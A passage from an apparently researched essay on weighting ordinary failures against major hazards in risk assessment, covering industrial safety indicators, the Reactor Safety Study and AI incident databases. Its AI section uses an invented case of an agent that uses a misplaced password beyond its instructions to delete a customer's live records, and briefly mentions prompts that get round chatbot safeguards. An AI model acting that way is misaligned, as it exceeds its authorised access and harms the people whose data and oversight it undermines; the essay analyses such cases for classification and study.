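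The triangles had very different shapes because some hazards killed a large share of their victims and others hardly any. She concluded that small accidents can reveal the causes of large ones, including major chemical accidents, provided that both involve the same type of hazard. Combining all the types loses most of this information.

IOGP's draft figures for 2025 show the same thing on a smaller scale. The last column of this table gives the number of injuries per death, counting only injuries that caused at least one lost day of work.

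| Cause | Lost-work-day injuries | Deaths | Injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips on the level | 195 | 0 | none died |
| Caught in, under or between objects | 154 | 9 | 17 |
| Struck by an object that was not dropped | 138 | 8 | 17 |
| Falls from height | 56 | 5 | 11 |
| Explosion, fire or burns | 56 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropped objects | 29 | 8 | 4 |
| Drowning and other water accidents | 3 | 4 | less than 1 |

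There were few deaths, so the ratios would be different in another year. Still, a manager who ranked these causes by injuries would put slips first and drowning last, although drowning killed four people and slips killed nobody. The accident triangle hardly applies to drowning, because people who go overboard either are rescued more or less unhurt or die.

Even when accidents from the same hazard share causes, a small one isn't always a small version of a disaster. Explosions and burns caused 56 lost-work-day injuries in the table, but some of those may have been scalds from hot water or flashes from a welding torch. Anyone looking for precursors of an explosion needs to know which barriers failed, and a worker's burned hand may not show that. The overfilled towers at Texas City were far better precursors, although they usually hurt nobody.

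Deeper causes such as fatigue, poor supervision and deferred repairs can also contribute to different types of hazard. This is the best remaining argument for using injury rates. A badly run site will probably have more accidents of every kind, so a high injury rate ought to worry people about the process too. But a low rate shouldn't reassure them in the same way, because a company can improve its injury rate with gloves, handrails and observation programmes while its pipes corrode, which is roughly what BP did.

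### Separate indicators for process safety

Measuring process safety directly is the obvious alternative to relying on injury rates. After Texas City, the CSB asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, to develop indicators for it. API published the result in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 and has revised it since. It has four tiers. The money thresholds below are from the 2016 edition.

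| Tier | What it counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A release that kills somebody or causes a lost-time injury, prompts an official evacuation, or starts a fire that does at least $100,000 of damage |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A release that causes a less serious recordable injury, or a fire that does at least $2,500 of damage |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Liquid above its safe level, a relief valve that has to open, a pipe wall that turns out to be too thin |
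| 4 | How well the company maintains its barriers | Overdue inspections, unfinished repairs, missed training |

A release that harms nobody can also qualify for Tier 1 or 2 if it is large enough. The threshold depends on the material. For Tier 1, it is about 25 kg in an hour for chlorine and 1,000 kg for many highly flammable liquids. An injury counts in either tier only if it results from a release, so a worker's fall from a ladder in a process unit is excluded. A burn from escaping steam is included if the worker misses a shift, although few people would call steam a refinery's main hazard.

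Companies can compare their Tier 1 and Tier 2 results because the definitions are the same everywhere. They choose their own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, so these are more relevant to the site but nearly useless for comparing companies.

The scheme looks good when applied to Texas City, where the high liquid levels at start-up would have been Tier 3 events and the overdue inspections would have appeared in Tier 4. But this is hindsight, and it doesn't show how many refineries had similar figures and never exploded. There seems to be surprisingly little research on that. In a 2016 literature review, Swuste and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether any process-safety indicators predict accidents.

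Like other rare events, upper-tier events are a weak basis for judging a single site. A refinery that averages one Tier 1 event a year will have none in about 37% of years, even if its safety hasn't improved. Counts across an industry are larger, but they still don't track deaths closely from one year to the next. Frost reports that IOGP's members had the same number of Tier 1 events in 2025 as in 2024, but fewer deaths from process accidents. He takes this as a warning that the number of deaths "could easily" have been higher. That is reasonable, since whether a release kills anyone depends partly on who is nearby, but two years in which deaths fell and Tier 1 events didn't can't confirm that Tier 1 events predict deaths.

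There is some evidence that safety surveys can give earlier warning. Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet (2011) found that Norwegian offshore installations where staff gave less favourable answers in these surveys tended to have more hydrocarbon leaks. Leaks are a necessary step towards many disasters, and they happen often enough to study.

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, has counted such precursors separately from injuries for years. Nobody died on the Norwegian shelf in 2025, but the *RNNP 2025 press release* lists 34 near misses with the potential for a major accident, including five leaks that didn't ignite and 15 well control incidents, one of them serious. The total has been stable since 2013, which suggests that the underlying danger hasn't gone away, though the count doesn't show how close any of the 34 came to becoming a major accident.

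Even without proof that they predict accidents, these indicators deserve more attention than the injury rate because there is a known physical path from an overfilled tower or a thin pipe wall to an explosion. But counts in the lower tiers can also be distorted. If managers reward low numbers, operators can stop reporting alarms, just as workers can stop reporting sprains. A sudden fall in Tier 3 events may mean fewer events or less reporting, and finding out which requires a visit to the control room.

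### The drains at Pirbright, 2007

A release in England showed that biological laboratories have the same problem. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a Surrey farm a few miles from Pirbright. A government-funded research institute and the vaccine maker Merial shared a site there, and both worked with the live virus. The infected cattle had a strain that laboratories used but that wasn't known to be circulating in animals anywhere.

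Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought that the virus most likely escaped through the drains. Merial grew it in batches of thousands of litres. The company treated its waste water with acid, but some live virus could survive and enter the pipes leading to a final treatment plant run by the institute. The pipes were old, with cracks, intruding tree roots and unsealed manholes. The investigators' best explanation was that virus leaked into the soil, heavy rain in July helped spread it, and builders' lorries carried contaminated mud off the site and along a road near the first infected farm.

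People at the site had known for several years that the drains needed work, and the institute, the company and the government had discussed at length who should pay. Eight farms were eventually infected. An official review by Iain Anderson put the cost at about £47 million for the government and £100 million for the livestock industry.

No injury rate could have warned of the foot-and-mouth release at Pirbright, because the disease almost never infects people and nobody at the site got hurt. A count of known releases would have been little better, since nobody noticed a release until the outbreak. An indicator like those in Tier 4, such as the number of overdue repairs on anything that contains live virus, could have worked, but only if somebody had listed the drains as a barrier. A cracked drain is a fairly low maintenance priority on most sites, but at Pirbright the drains were part of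 the containment for a virus that could shut down the country's livestock exports, and the cost of repairs should have been weighed against that risk.

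## How to weight ordinary failures in a risk assessment

The maintenance list at a site like Pirbright might include both a cracked drain and a loose stair rail. The rail can injure somebody directly, while the drain is harmless until something dangerous runs through it. To compare them, a risk assessor can give each ordinary failure a weight with two parts, the harm it does directly and the harm it does by releasing the main hazard:

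weight = (*f* × *c*) + (*f* × *p* × *C*)

Here *f* is how many times a year the failure happens, *c* is the average harm it does directly, *p* is the chance that it gets past every barrier, and *C* is the average harm from a release. If the assessor measures harm in deaths, the weight is the expected number of deaths a year.

Suppose a plant has one ordinary accident every two years (*f* = 0.5), each of which kills one person (*c* = 1), and a release would kill 10,000 (*C* = 10,000). The direct part is always half a death a year, but the other part depends on *p*:

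| Chance of passing every barrier (*p*) | Direct deaths a year | Deaths a year through releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The two parts are equal when *p* = *c*/*C*, which is 1 in 10,000 here. The frequency cancels out, so more accidents increase both parts without changing which is larger.

Some releases start without any ordinary failure, as when a correctly stored chemical decomposes. The assessor should add these separately, as their frequency times *C*. If the plant averages one such release every 10,000 years, that adds one expected death a year, and better driving or maintenance will not remove it.

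It is better to do this calculation separately for each kind of failure. A fall in the car park has practically no chance of causing a release, while a forklift crash beside a chlorine tank might have a considerable one. A wrongly reassembled relief valve does no direct harm, but it raises *p* for every failure the valve is there to contain, so the assessor should count it only once, in *p*.

### What a clean record shows

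Suppose the plant has run for 30 years with 15 ordinary accidents and no release. That record is only weak evidence that the barriers work.

If each accident has a chance *p* of causing a release, the chance of getting through *n* accidents without one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Statisticians commonly find the *p* at which this chance falls to 5% and treat higher values of *p* as implausible. That *p* is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication and might conclude that they never would.

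For 15 accidents, the rule gives an upper limit of 20%. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule for more than 30 cases, and the exact limit for 15 is 18%. With either limit, the record is compatible with every row of the table except perhaps the last. The plant would need about 30,000 accidents without a release to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, where the two parts are equal. At one accident every two years, that would take 60,000 years, or 60 years for a thousand identical plants together.

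That doesn't mean the assessor should use 20% as the estimate. Doing so would imply 1,000 expected deaths a year and give more weight to hazards with shorter records, since these have higher limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that, in decision-making, upper limits chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It proposes starting from a probability distribution that represents everything already known about the risk, then updating it with the record. Multiplying several upper limits together is even worse, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, because the pessimism compounds.

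With 15 accidents, the starting distribution will largely determine the answer, and a sceptic could call it just somebody's opinion, so other people need to be able to see it and argue with it. The assessor can make it less of a guess by looking at each barrier separately, since a valve or an alarm may have been tested thousands of times even if the whole plant has never had a release.

### Event trees and shared causes

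An *event tree* is a diagram that breaks *p* into parts. It starts with an initiating event and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence. To analyze the failure of a single barrier, engineers often use a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the failure to the faulty parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

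The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) contains a good example. (The NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had just taken over the regulation of American reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission.) A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so something has to keep cooling it. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the analysts estimated these chances:

- The plant loses power from the grid about 0.2 times a year.
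- The backup water supply then fails 0.00015 of the time.
- Nobody restores the power within about an hour 0.2 of the time.

Multiplied together, these give 0.000006, or six core melts in a million years of operation.

The middle number, the probability that the backup supply fails, is nearly four times as high as it would be with the grid working, when it is only 0.00004. Some of the backup supply's pumps run on electricity, so without the grid they depend on emergency diesel generators, and Surry shared one of these with the reactor next door. The loss of power therefore both starts the accident and weakens a barrier against it. An analyst who treated the loss of power and the failure of the backup supply as independent would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost four.

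Shared causes can matter much more than that. If the invented plant has two barriers that each fail independently once in 100 accidents, *p* is 1 in 10,000. If one accident in 1,000 also disables both at once, as the break-up of the bomber over Goldsboro disabled several safety devices, *p* rises to about 11 in 10,000. Expected deaths from releases then rise from 0.5 to 5.5 a year, even though each barrier on its own looks almost as reliable as before.

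The regulators had already met this problem in the 1960s, when they hired a contractor to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion a year, according to *WASH-1400*, Bartel's (2016) history of the Reactor Safety Study. At the lower risk, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The regulators rejected the estimates and attributed much of the error to shared causes of failure.

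### Which barrier deserves the money

Once an assessor has a tree, they can use *importance measures* to see how much each part of it matters. *Risk reduction worth* measures how far the total risk would fall if a component never failed, and *risk achievement worth* measures how far it would rise if the component were missing.

The invented plant now has seven expected deaths a year: 0.5 directly from ordinary accidents, 5.5 from the releases they cause, and 1 from releases that start on their own. This is what various changes would do:

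| Change | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Halve the number of ordinary accidents | 4.0 |
| Perfect the first barrier, but leave the shared cause | 6.5 |
| Remove the shared cause | 2.0 |
| Remove the first barrier | 56.5 |

The first barrier is hardly worth improving, but removing it would multiply the deaths by eight. A manager considering relaxing the controls on a hazard, such as radiation at the Atomic Energy Commission's sites, therefore needs the second measure rather than the first.

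In this case, halving ordinary accidents saves three lives a year, a quarter of a life directly and the rest indirectly. So there can be a strong case for preventing them even at a plant where the main hazard accounts for nearly all the expected harm. But removing the shared cause saves more lives, and might only require having different fitters maintain the two barriers.

### The Reactor Safety Study

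For years, reactor designers had worried most about a large pipe breaking and the cooling water rushing out. In 1957, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who thought the chance was "exceedingly low", at around one in a million a year. Some experts refused to give a number, and the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

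Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the attempt to do better. Starting in 1972, 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For Surry they estimated the following frequencies, per million years of reactor operation:

| Initiating event | Times it happens | Core melts that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break (hole over 6 inches across) | 100 | 3 |
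| Medium leak (2 to 6 inches) | 300 | 6 |
| Small leak (half an inch to 2 inches) | 1,000 | 20 |

The estimated risk of a core melt was nearly seven times as high from small leaks as from large breaks, because small leaks happen more often. Each small leak was only slightly less likely than a large break to end in a melt (2% against 3%), because the emergency cooling for small leaks wasn't much more reliable than the cooling for large breaks.

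Equipment upsets were important too. A reactor had to shut down about ten times a year, and the cooling had to work each time. At Peach Bottom, the analysts put the chance of the cooling failing at 1.6 in a million per shutdown. That came to nearly 20 core melts per million years, far more than the total from all the plant's pipe breaks and leaks.

Human error appears throughout the analysis. After a large break at Surry, for instance, operators would have to realign the emergency cooling system by hand after the first phase, and the estimated chance of failure in the second phase depended largely on how likely they were to get this wrong.

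The most striking result concerned two valves in series that kept high-pressure water from the reactor out of a low-pressure system running outside the containment building. One valve could stick open without anyone knowing, and if the other then broke, radioactive material would have a direct path to the atmosphere. The analysts expected this accident only about four times in a million years, but it dominated their estimates of the larger releases at Surry. They calculated that testing each valve monthly would make the accident about 20 times less likely, so testing may have been one of the best safety measures available.

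By contrast, a burst in the reactor's main steel vessel would not have made much difference unless it were at least 100 times more likely than the analysts thought, though people might expect such an event to matter most.

### Browns Ferry, Three Mile Island and the critics

On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was revising its draft, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables. The flame ignited the foam seal. The fire lasted seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators lost many of their instruments and had to improvise repairs to shut the reactors down safely. The core stayed covered and no significant radiation escaped.

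The Browns Ferry fire was an ordinary failure that disabled many barriers at once, and the study team had treated such fires only briefly. The team had judged that a fire was fairly unlikely to start near important cables and that the separation between cables would limit the damage. After Browns Ferry, it estimated that fire would cause about ten core melts per million reactor-years, a fifth of the rate from all other causes. It concluded that its original judgement was still reasonable, but conceded that an analysis of one fire might not apply to others. A fifth is within the study's margin of error, but it is three times the total contribution of large pipe breaks at Surry. Leaving fire out would therefore have been a serious mistake for anyone using the tree to set priorities.

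The critics mostly attacked the study's certainty. Its summary claimed that other disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof of safety. At a congressman's request, the NRC then appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but objected to how the study handled fires, earthquakes and human error, among other things. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they thought the error bounds were "greatly understated", according to *Reports Summary Wash 1400*. The power industry's research institute,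 EPRI, found that its earlier reviews broadly agreed with the group's findings.

The comparison with other disasters was also weak because it counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident. The team left out later deaths because it had no such figures for other causes. Yet for the sort of accident expected once in a million reactor-years, it predicted 170 extra cancer deaths a year, mostly over the following few decades. That could add up to several thousand deaths, none of which appear in the best-known charts.

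In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. The backup pumps couldn't help because somebody had left valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held, and the public received very little radiation.

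This was in effect a small leak made worse by a maintenance error and misleading instruments, and the study had drawn attention to these kinds of failure. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, later called the study a "tour de force" and said that, 40 years on, it had missed no important accident sequences. That is perhaps too generous, because the analysts had studied a different reactor design and, as Bartel points out, had no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed.

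The accident also bears on the study's overall estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants of this type had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a melt in that time was roughly 2%. One accident can't prove that the estimate was too low, but it should have made people suspect so. *NUREG-1150*, the NRC's later study of five plants, advises caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, partly because of events that nobody has considered.

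An event tree is therefore better for comparing sequences than for adding them up. If every number in the table is three times too low, small leaks still matter more than large breaks, but the total is also three times too low. The two-part weight needs an absolute figure, and an error of that size could change its result by moving *p* from one side of *c*/*C* to the other.

### Whether good management can keep *p* low

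In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew on Three Mile Island to argue that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems with two features. The first is *interactive complexity*, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't understand at the time. The second is *tight coupling*, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A nuclear plant has both features, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so mistakes there rarely turn into disasters. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

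Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied why some organisations with dangerous technology had so few disasters. They spent time on aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear plant. They found constant training, overlapping checks, authority for junior staff to stop an operation, and rewards for admitting mistakes. Their findings became known as *high-reliability theory*. In a story these researchers like to tell, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. His commander sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it, and commended the sailor in front of the crew the next day. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the commander was in effect weighting a trivial failure by *p* and *C* rather than by *c*.

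Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree about how low *p* can go. Perrow thought there was a limit, because the tree will always lack some branches and new barriers bring new shared causes of failure. The Berkeley group thought a good organisation could find many of the missing branches by paying close attention to small failures.

Three Mile Island offers some support for the second view. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor by the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core, but no clear instruction reached Three Mile Island in time. Given that warning, it is hard to call the accident unforeseeable. Perrow himself later accepted that many famous disasters, including Bhopal,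 came from bad management rather than complexity.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the history to favour high reliability theory, but his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. One of his examples shows how an extra barrier can create a new path to disaster. In 1968 a bomber crashed near Thule, where it had been watching over a radar station to provide backup warning of a Soviet attack. If the crash had destroyed the station or set off a bomb, it could have looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm.

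La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that accidents could be avoided for ever, and the theories are probably less opposed than they appear. The evidence for high reliability comes mainly from work like landing aircraft, which crews do thousands of times a year, with frequent small mishaps to learn from. There, *p* is measurable and effort visibly reduces it. Weapons commanders had few accidents to learn from and kept many of them secret, so a low *p* was much harder to achieve and even harder to demonstrate. Where an organisation gets little feedback, it would be sensible to rely less on managing *p* and more on reducing *C*, for instance by storing less of the dangerous material or moving it away from people.

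### When a few accidents do most of the harm

So far *C* has been a single number, but releases vary in size, and in many industries their harm has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. Suppose that nine out of ten releases at the invented plant would kill 100 people and the tenth would kill 99,100. The average is still 10,000. If the industry has had two releases, there is an 81% chance that both were small. In that case, an assessor who relies on the record will put *C* at 100. The point at which the two parts of the weight are equal then moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the assessor may wrongly conclude that ordinary accidents matter mainly for the people they hurt directly.

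A past average from a heavy-tailed record will usually be too low. After a rare large event, the average jumps and may be too high for a while.

Energy accidents seem to behave this way. In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam in China and others downstream, and about 26,000 people drowned. By some estimates, many more died of hunger and disease. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, who keep a database of severe energy accidents, attribute about 30,000 deaths to hydropower between 1969 and 2000. That averages roughly 940 deaths a year, or about 125 if Banqiao is excluded.

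In a 2017 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 nuclear events in their data combined. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. Somebody reviewing the record in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, would probably have seen only the improvement.

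Their figures fit a curve on which an accident 100 times as costly is only 10 to 16 times as rare. On such a curve, larger accidents contribute more to the expected cost than smaller ones at every scale, so the average is infinite unless something limits the worst case. In practice, factors such as the amount of material on the site or the number of people within reach do limit it, and an assessor has to estimate that limit to get a usable *C*.

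They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, not counting any safety improvements made since 2011. This forecast is very uncertain because the tail depends heavily on two accidents, one of them in a Soviet design that most countries never used, and because the cost of an evacuation depends on political decisions as well as physics.

Rasmussen's team had built something similar into its estimates before either accident. By its figures, only about one core melt in 500 would quickly kill 100 or more people, but those few would probably account for most of the expected early deaths. The most likely core melt would cause less than one death, so it is a poor guide to the average death toll.

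### The Yucca Mountain forecast

The US Department of Energy once planned to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Its assessment of the journey there, which Sweeney, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Impacts of Transportation to the Potential Repository at Yucca Mountain*, summarise, has real estimates for both parts of the weight. It compares a plan that relied mostly on trucks, with about 53,000 truck shipments over 24 years, with one that relied mostly on trains. These are the deaths it forecast:

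| Cause of death | Mostly truck | Mostly rail |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 5 | 3 |
| Radiation from accidents | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Routine radiation, workers | 11.7 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Routine radiation, public | 2.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Vehicle exhaust | 0.95 | 0.6–0.8 |
| **Total** | **about 20** | **about 6** |

The first two rows correspond to the two parts of the weight. In the truck plan, the direct part is 25,000 times as large as the part due to a release. The analysts expected 66 accidents and assumed that 99.99% of accidents would release nothing and leave the cask's shielding in place. So *p* is about 1 in 10,000, the same as the break-even value for the invented plant, but here *C* is tiny. Dividing 0.0002 deaths by the expected number of damaging accidents (0.0066) gives about 0.03 deaths per damaging accident. Even if all 66 accidents had damaged a cask that badly, radiation would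 have caused about two deaths, which is fewer than the traffic deaths. Somebody who read only these two rows would reasonably conclude that the danger of moving nuclear waste comes from traffic accidents.

The next two rows reverse that conclusion. Casks give off a little radiation even when nothing goes wrong, and the forecast includes about 14 latent cancer fatalities from this routine exposure, mostly among workers, including those who load the casks. With these included, the forecast has nearly three times as many deaths from radiation as from traffic. The formula omits these deaths because they don't come from an accident, so an assessor has to add them separately, as with releases that start on their own.

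Worker deaths are easy to miss. In their abstract, Sweeney and colleagues give about eight deaths for the truck plan, but that figure covers only the general population. It leaves out the 11.7 deaths among workers, which are more than half the total.

The omission would also affect which remedies people choose. With only the first two rows, the obvious remedies are better drivers and safer routes. With the full table, thicker shielding, less time beside the casks, and rail transport all look more valuable. Moving from trucks to trains prevents two traffic deaths and about 12 deaths from routine radiation, but more than doubles the forecast deaths from radiation in accidents. A planner who cared only about radioactive releases would therefore choose trucks, whereas the department preferred rail.

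The estimate of 14 deaths from routine exposure is less certain than the estimate of five from traffic. Analysts can base traffic forecasts on many recorded crashes, but for routine exposure they multiply small doses by an assumed number of cancers per unit of dose, and scientists still disagree about how well this works at very low doses. The team also made cautious assumptions where it was unsure. Still, the routine figure would have to be almost three times too high before traffic became the larger cause of death. Workers account for most of the routine figure, so the department could have checked it against their measured doses once shipments began, but the government abandoned the project around 2010, before any waste was shipped.

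## How AI incident records classify causes

To calculate the same two-part weight for AI, an assessor would need to know how often ordinary failures happen and how often such a failure leads a model to do serious harm. The nearest equivalents to the crash records behind the Yucca Mountain forecast are a few public incident databases. Their categories mostly describe the harm and whether anyone intended it, rather than what went wrong first.

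Two invented cases help to show what these records can capture:

- *The outage.* An ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. Somebody forgets to renew a security certificate, the system goes down for three hours, and a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late.
- *The agent.* A software firm tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to tidy a test server and touch nothing else. An administrator has left a password for the live system there by mistake. The agent uses it and deletes a customer's records, which cost €300,000 to restore.

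In the earlier four-way table, the outage is ordinary throughout. The agent case is an escalation because it began with an ordinary mistake, a misplaced password, which an ordinary cleanup script would not have found and used.

### What counts as an AI incident

Many official definitions draw on the one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The wording took more than 18 months of discussion, according to OECD's *Name it to tame it*. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out, an *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

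- injury or damage to the health of a person or group
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to communities, property or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is anything that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, so near misses count. (So far, "main hazard" has meant a standing danger rather than an event.) A *serious AI incident* involves a death or similarly grave harm, and an *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

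The OECD definition is broad enough to include deliberate misuse, psychological harm, financial loss and damage to a company's reputation. Both invented cases qualify. The outage counts because a malfunction indirectly led to a death, and the agent case counts because the agent harmed property. The definition doesn't favour either kind of failure, so any imbalance must come from how people find and code the incidents.

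The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that a nonprofit launched in 2020, defines an incident slightly differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). "Alleged" means that editors can accept a case before anyone has proved it. "Near harm" includes cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the OECD would call a hazard. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, so the threshold for entry may shift over time.

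The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) advises anyone who counts incidents to check how each database defines and collects them.

### Which schemes can record a wrong setting

Users of the AIID can apply several classification schemes to the same incidents. Three of them matter most here.

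*Goals, Methods and Failures* (GMF) classifies technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, such as face recognition, what technology it used, and what technical fault made it fail. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage of the report that supports it. Typical causes include too little training data and *concept drift*, in which the world changes until what the model learned no longer fits. GMF also covers implementation faults, so it could probably record a wrong setting. But it does not cover incidents without a technical failure, such as a deepfake scam.

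The *CSET taxonomy*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harm. Annotators record the type of harm, whether it was tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, and whether it has already occurred. They also note details such as the sector and location. None of this identifies an initiating event. CSET requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, which may exclude the outage, because the system wasn't doing anything at the time.

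The *MIT causal scheme* classifies a cause by whether it was a human or an AI system, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. This gives eight main combinations. The forgotten certificate and a doctor's decision to trust a bad recommendation would probably both count as human, unintentional and after deployment, so an analyst could not tell them apart using these categories.

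| Scheme | The outage | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Perhaps an implementation fault | Perhaps an implementation fault, for the misplaced password |
| CSET | Harm to health, if an outage counts as behaviour | Financial loss |
| MIT | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Human and unintentional, or AI and intentional; after deployment |

These are guesses at how a coder would decide. The case in the bottom right cell poses a familiar difficulty because the administrator set off the incident but the agent did the harm. It looks like a slip if the coder names the administrator as the cause, and like a model out of control if the coder names the agent.

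GMF is the most promising of the three taxonomies, but when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, annotators had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents, and the CSET taxonomy to 214. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares databases and rates the AIID's coverage of causes as partial because the fields are optional. The registry requires each of its own records to include at least one mechanism from a list of security risks for agents, or a statement that the incident falls outside the list.

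A form that the OECD published in 2025 may suit ordinary failures better. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), reporters can use it to record whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Somebody at the ambulance service could tick "human error" and mention the certificate, but a volunteer working from a newspaper article usually couldn't, because the article might mention only that the system went down.

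### What the analyses have found

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify every incident in the AIID. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the collection at 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, as of March 2026. MIT reports, on an undated page, that about half of the incidents were intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. The largest category is malicious actors, mostly people running frauds and scams, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

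Since ordinary failures are unintentional, they can make up at most about half of these incidents if the coding is right. The true share is probably much lower, because the unintentional half also includes biased algorithms, chatbots that give bad advice and anything else nobody intended. The intentional half doesn't measure the main hazard as defined earlier either, because it includes acts such as faking a celebrity's voice for a scam, which does real harm but is very different from building a weapon or breaking into a power grid.

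The 2% figure represents about 27 incidents. It is weak evidence that little goes wrong before deployment, because the people who see failures at that stage mostly work for the developer.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied to derive six mechanisms by which harm comes about, then tested them on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID.

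| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker manipulates the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions, gets worse or shows bias | Wrongful arrests after false face matches |
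| Failures of human oversight | Supervisors miss or accept a bad output | Staff who confirmed a flawed test for exam cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where somebody uses it | Shift-planning software that made Starbucks workers' hours unpredictable |

AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents (44.5%). In 48 incidents (24%), Hoffmann couldn't tell whether a developer had built the system to do harm or a user had misused it. Some incidents had more than one mechanism, so the shares can overlap.

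The 89 cases in this category include two very different kinds of failure, and only one is clearly ordinary. In Arkansas, a program that allocated home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated care hours for more than 19% of them. Any conventional program with the same mistakes would have done the same harm, so this was an ordinary failure under the milk test. A false match in face recognition is harder to call ordinary, because it comes from the way a model learns to recognise faces. It doesn't fit the definition of the main hazard either, since the model is neither acting outside its instructions nor giving anyone a dangerous capability.

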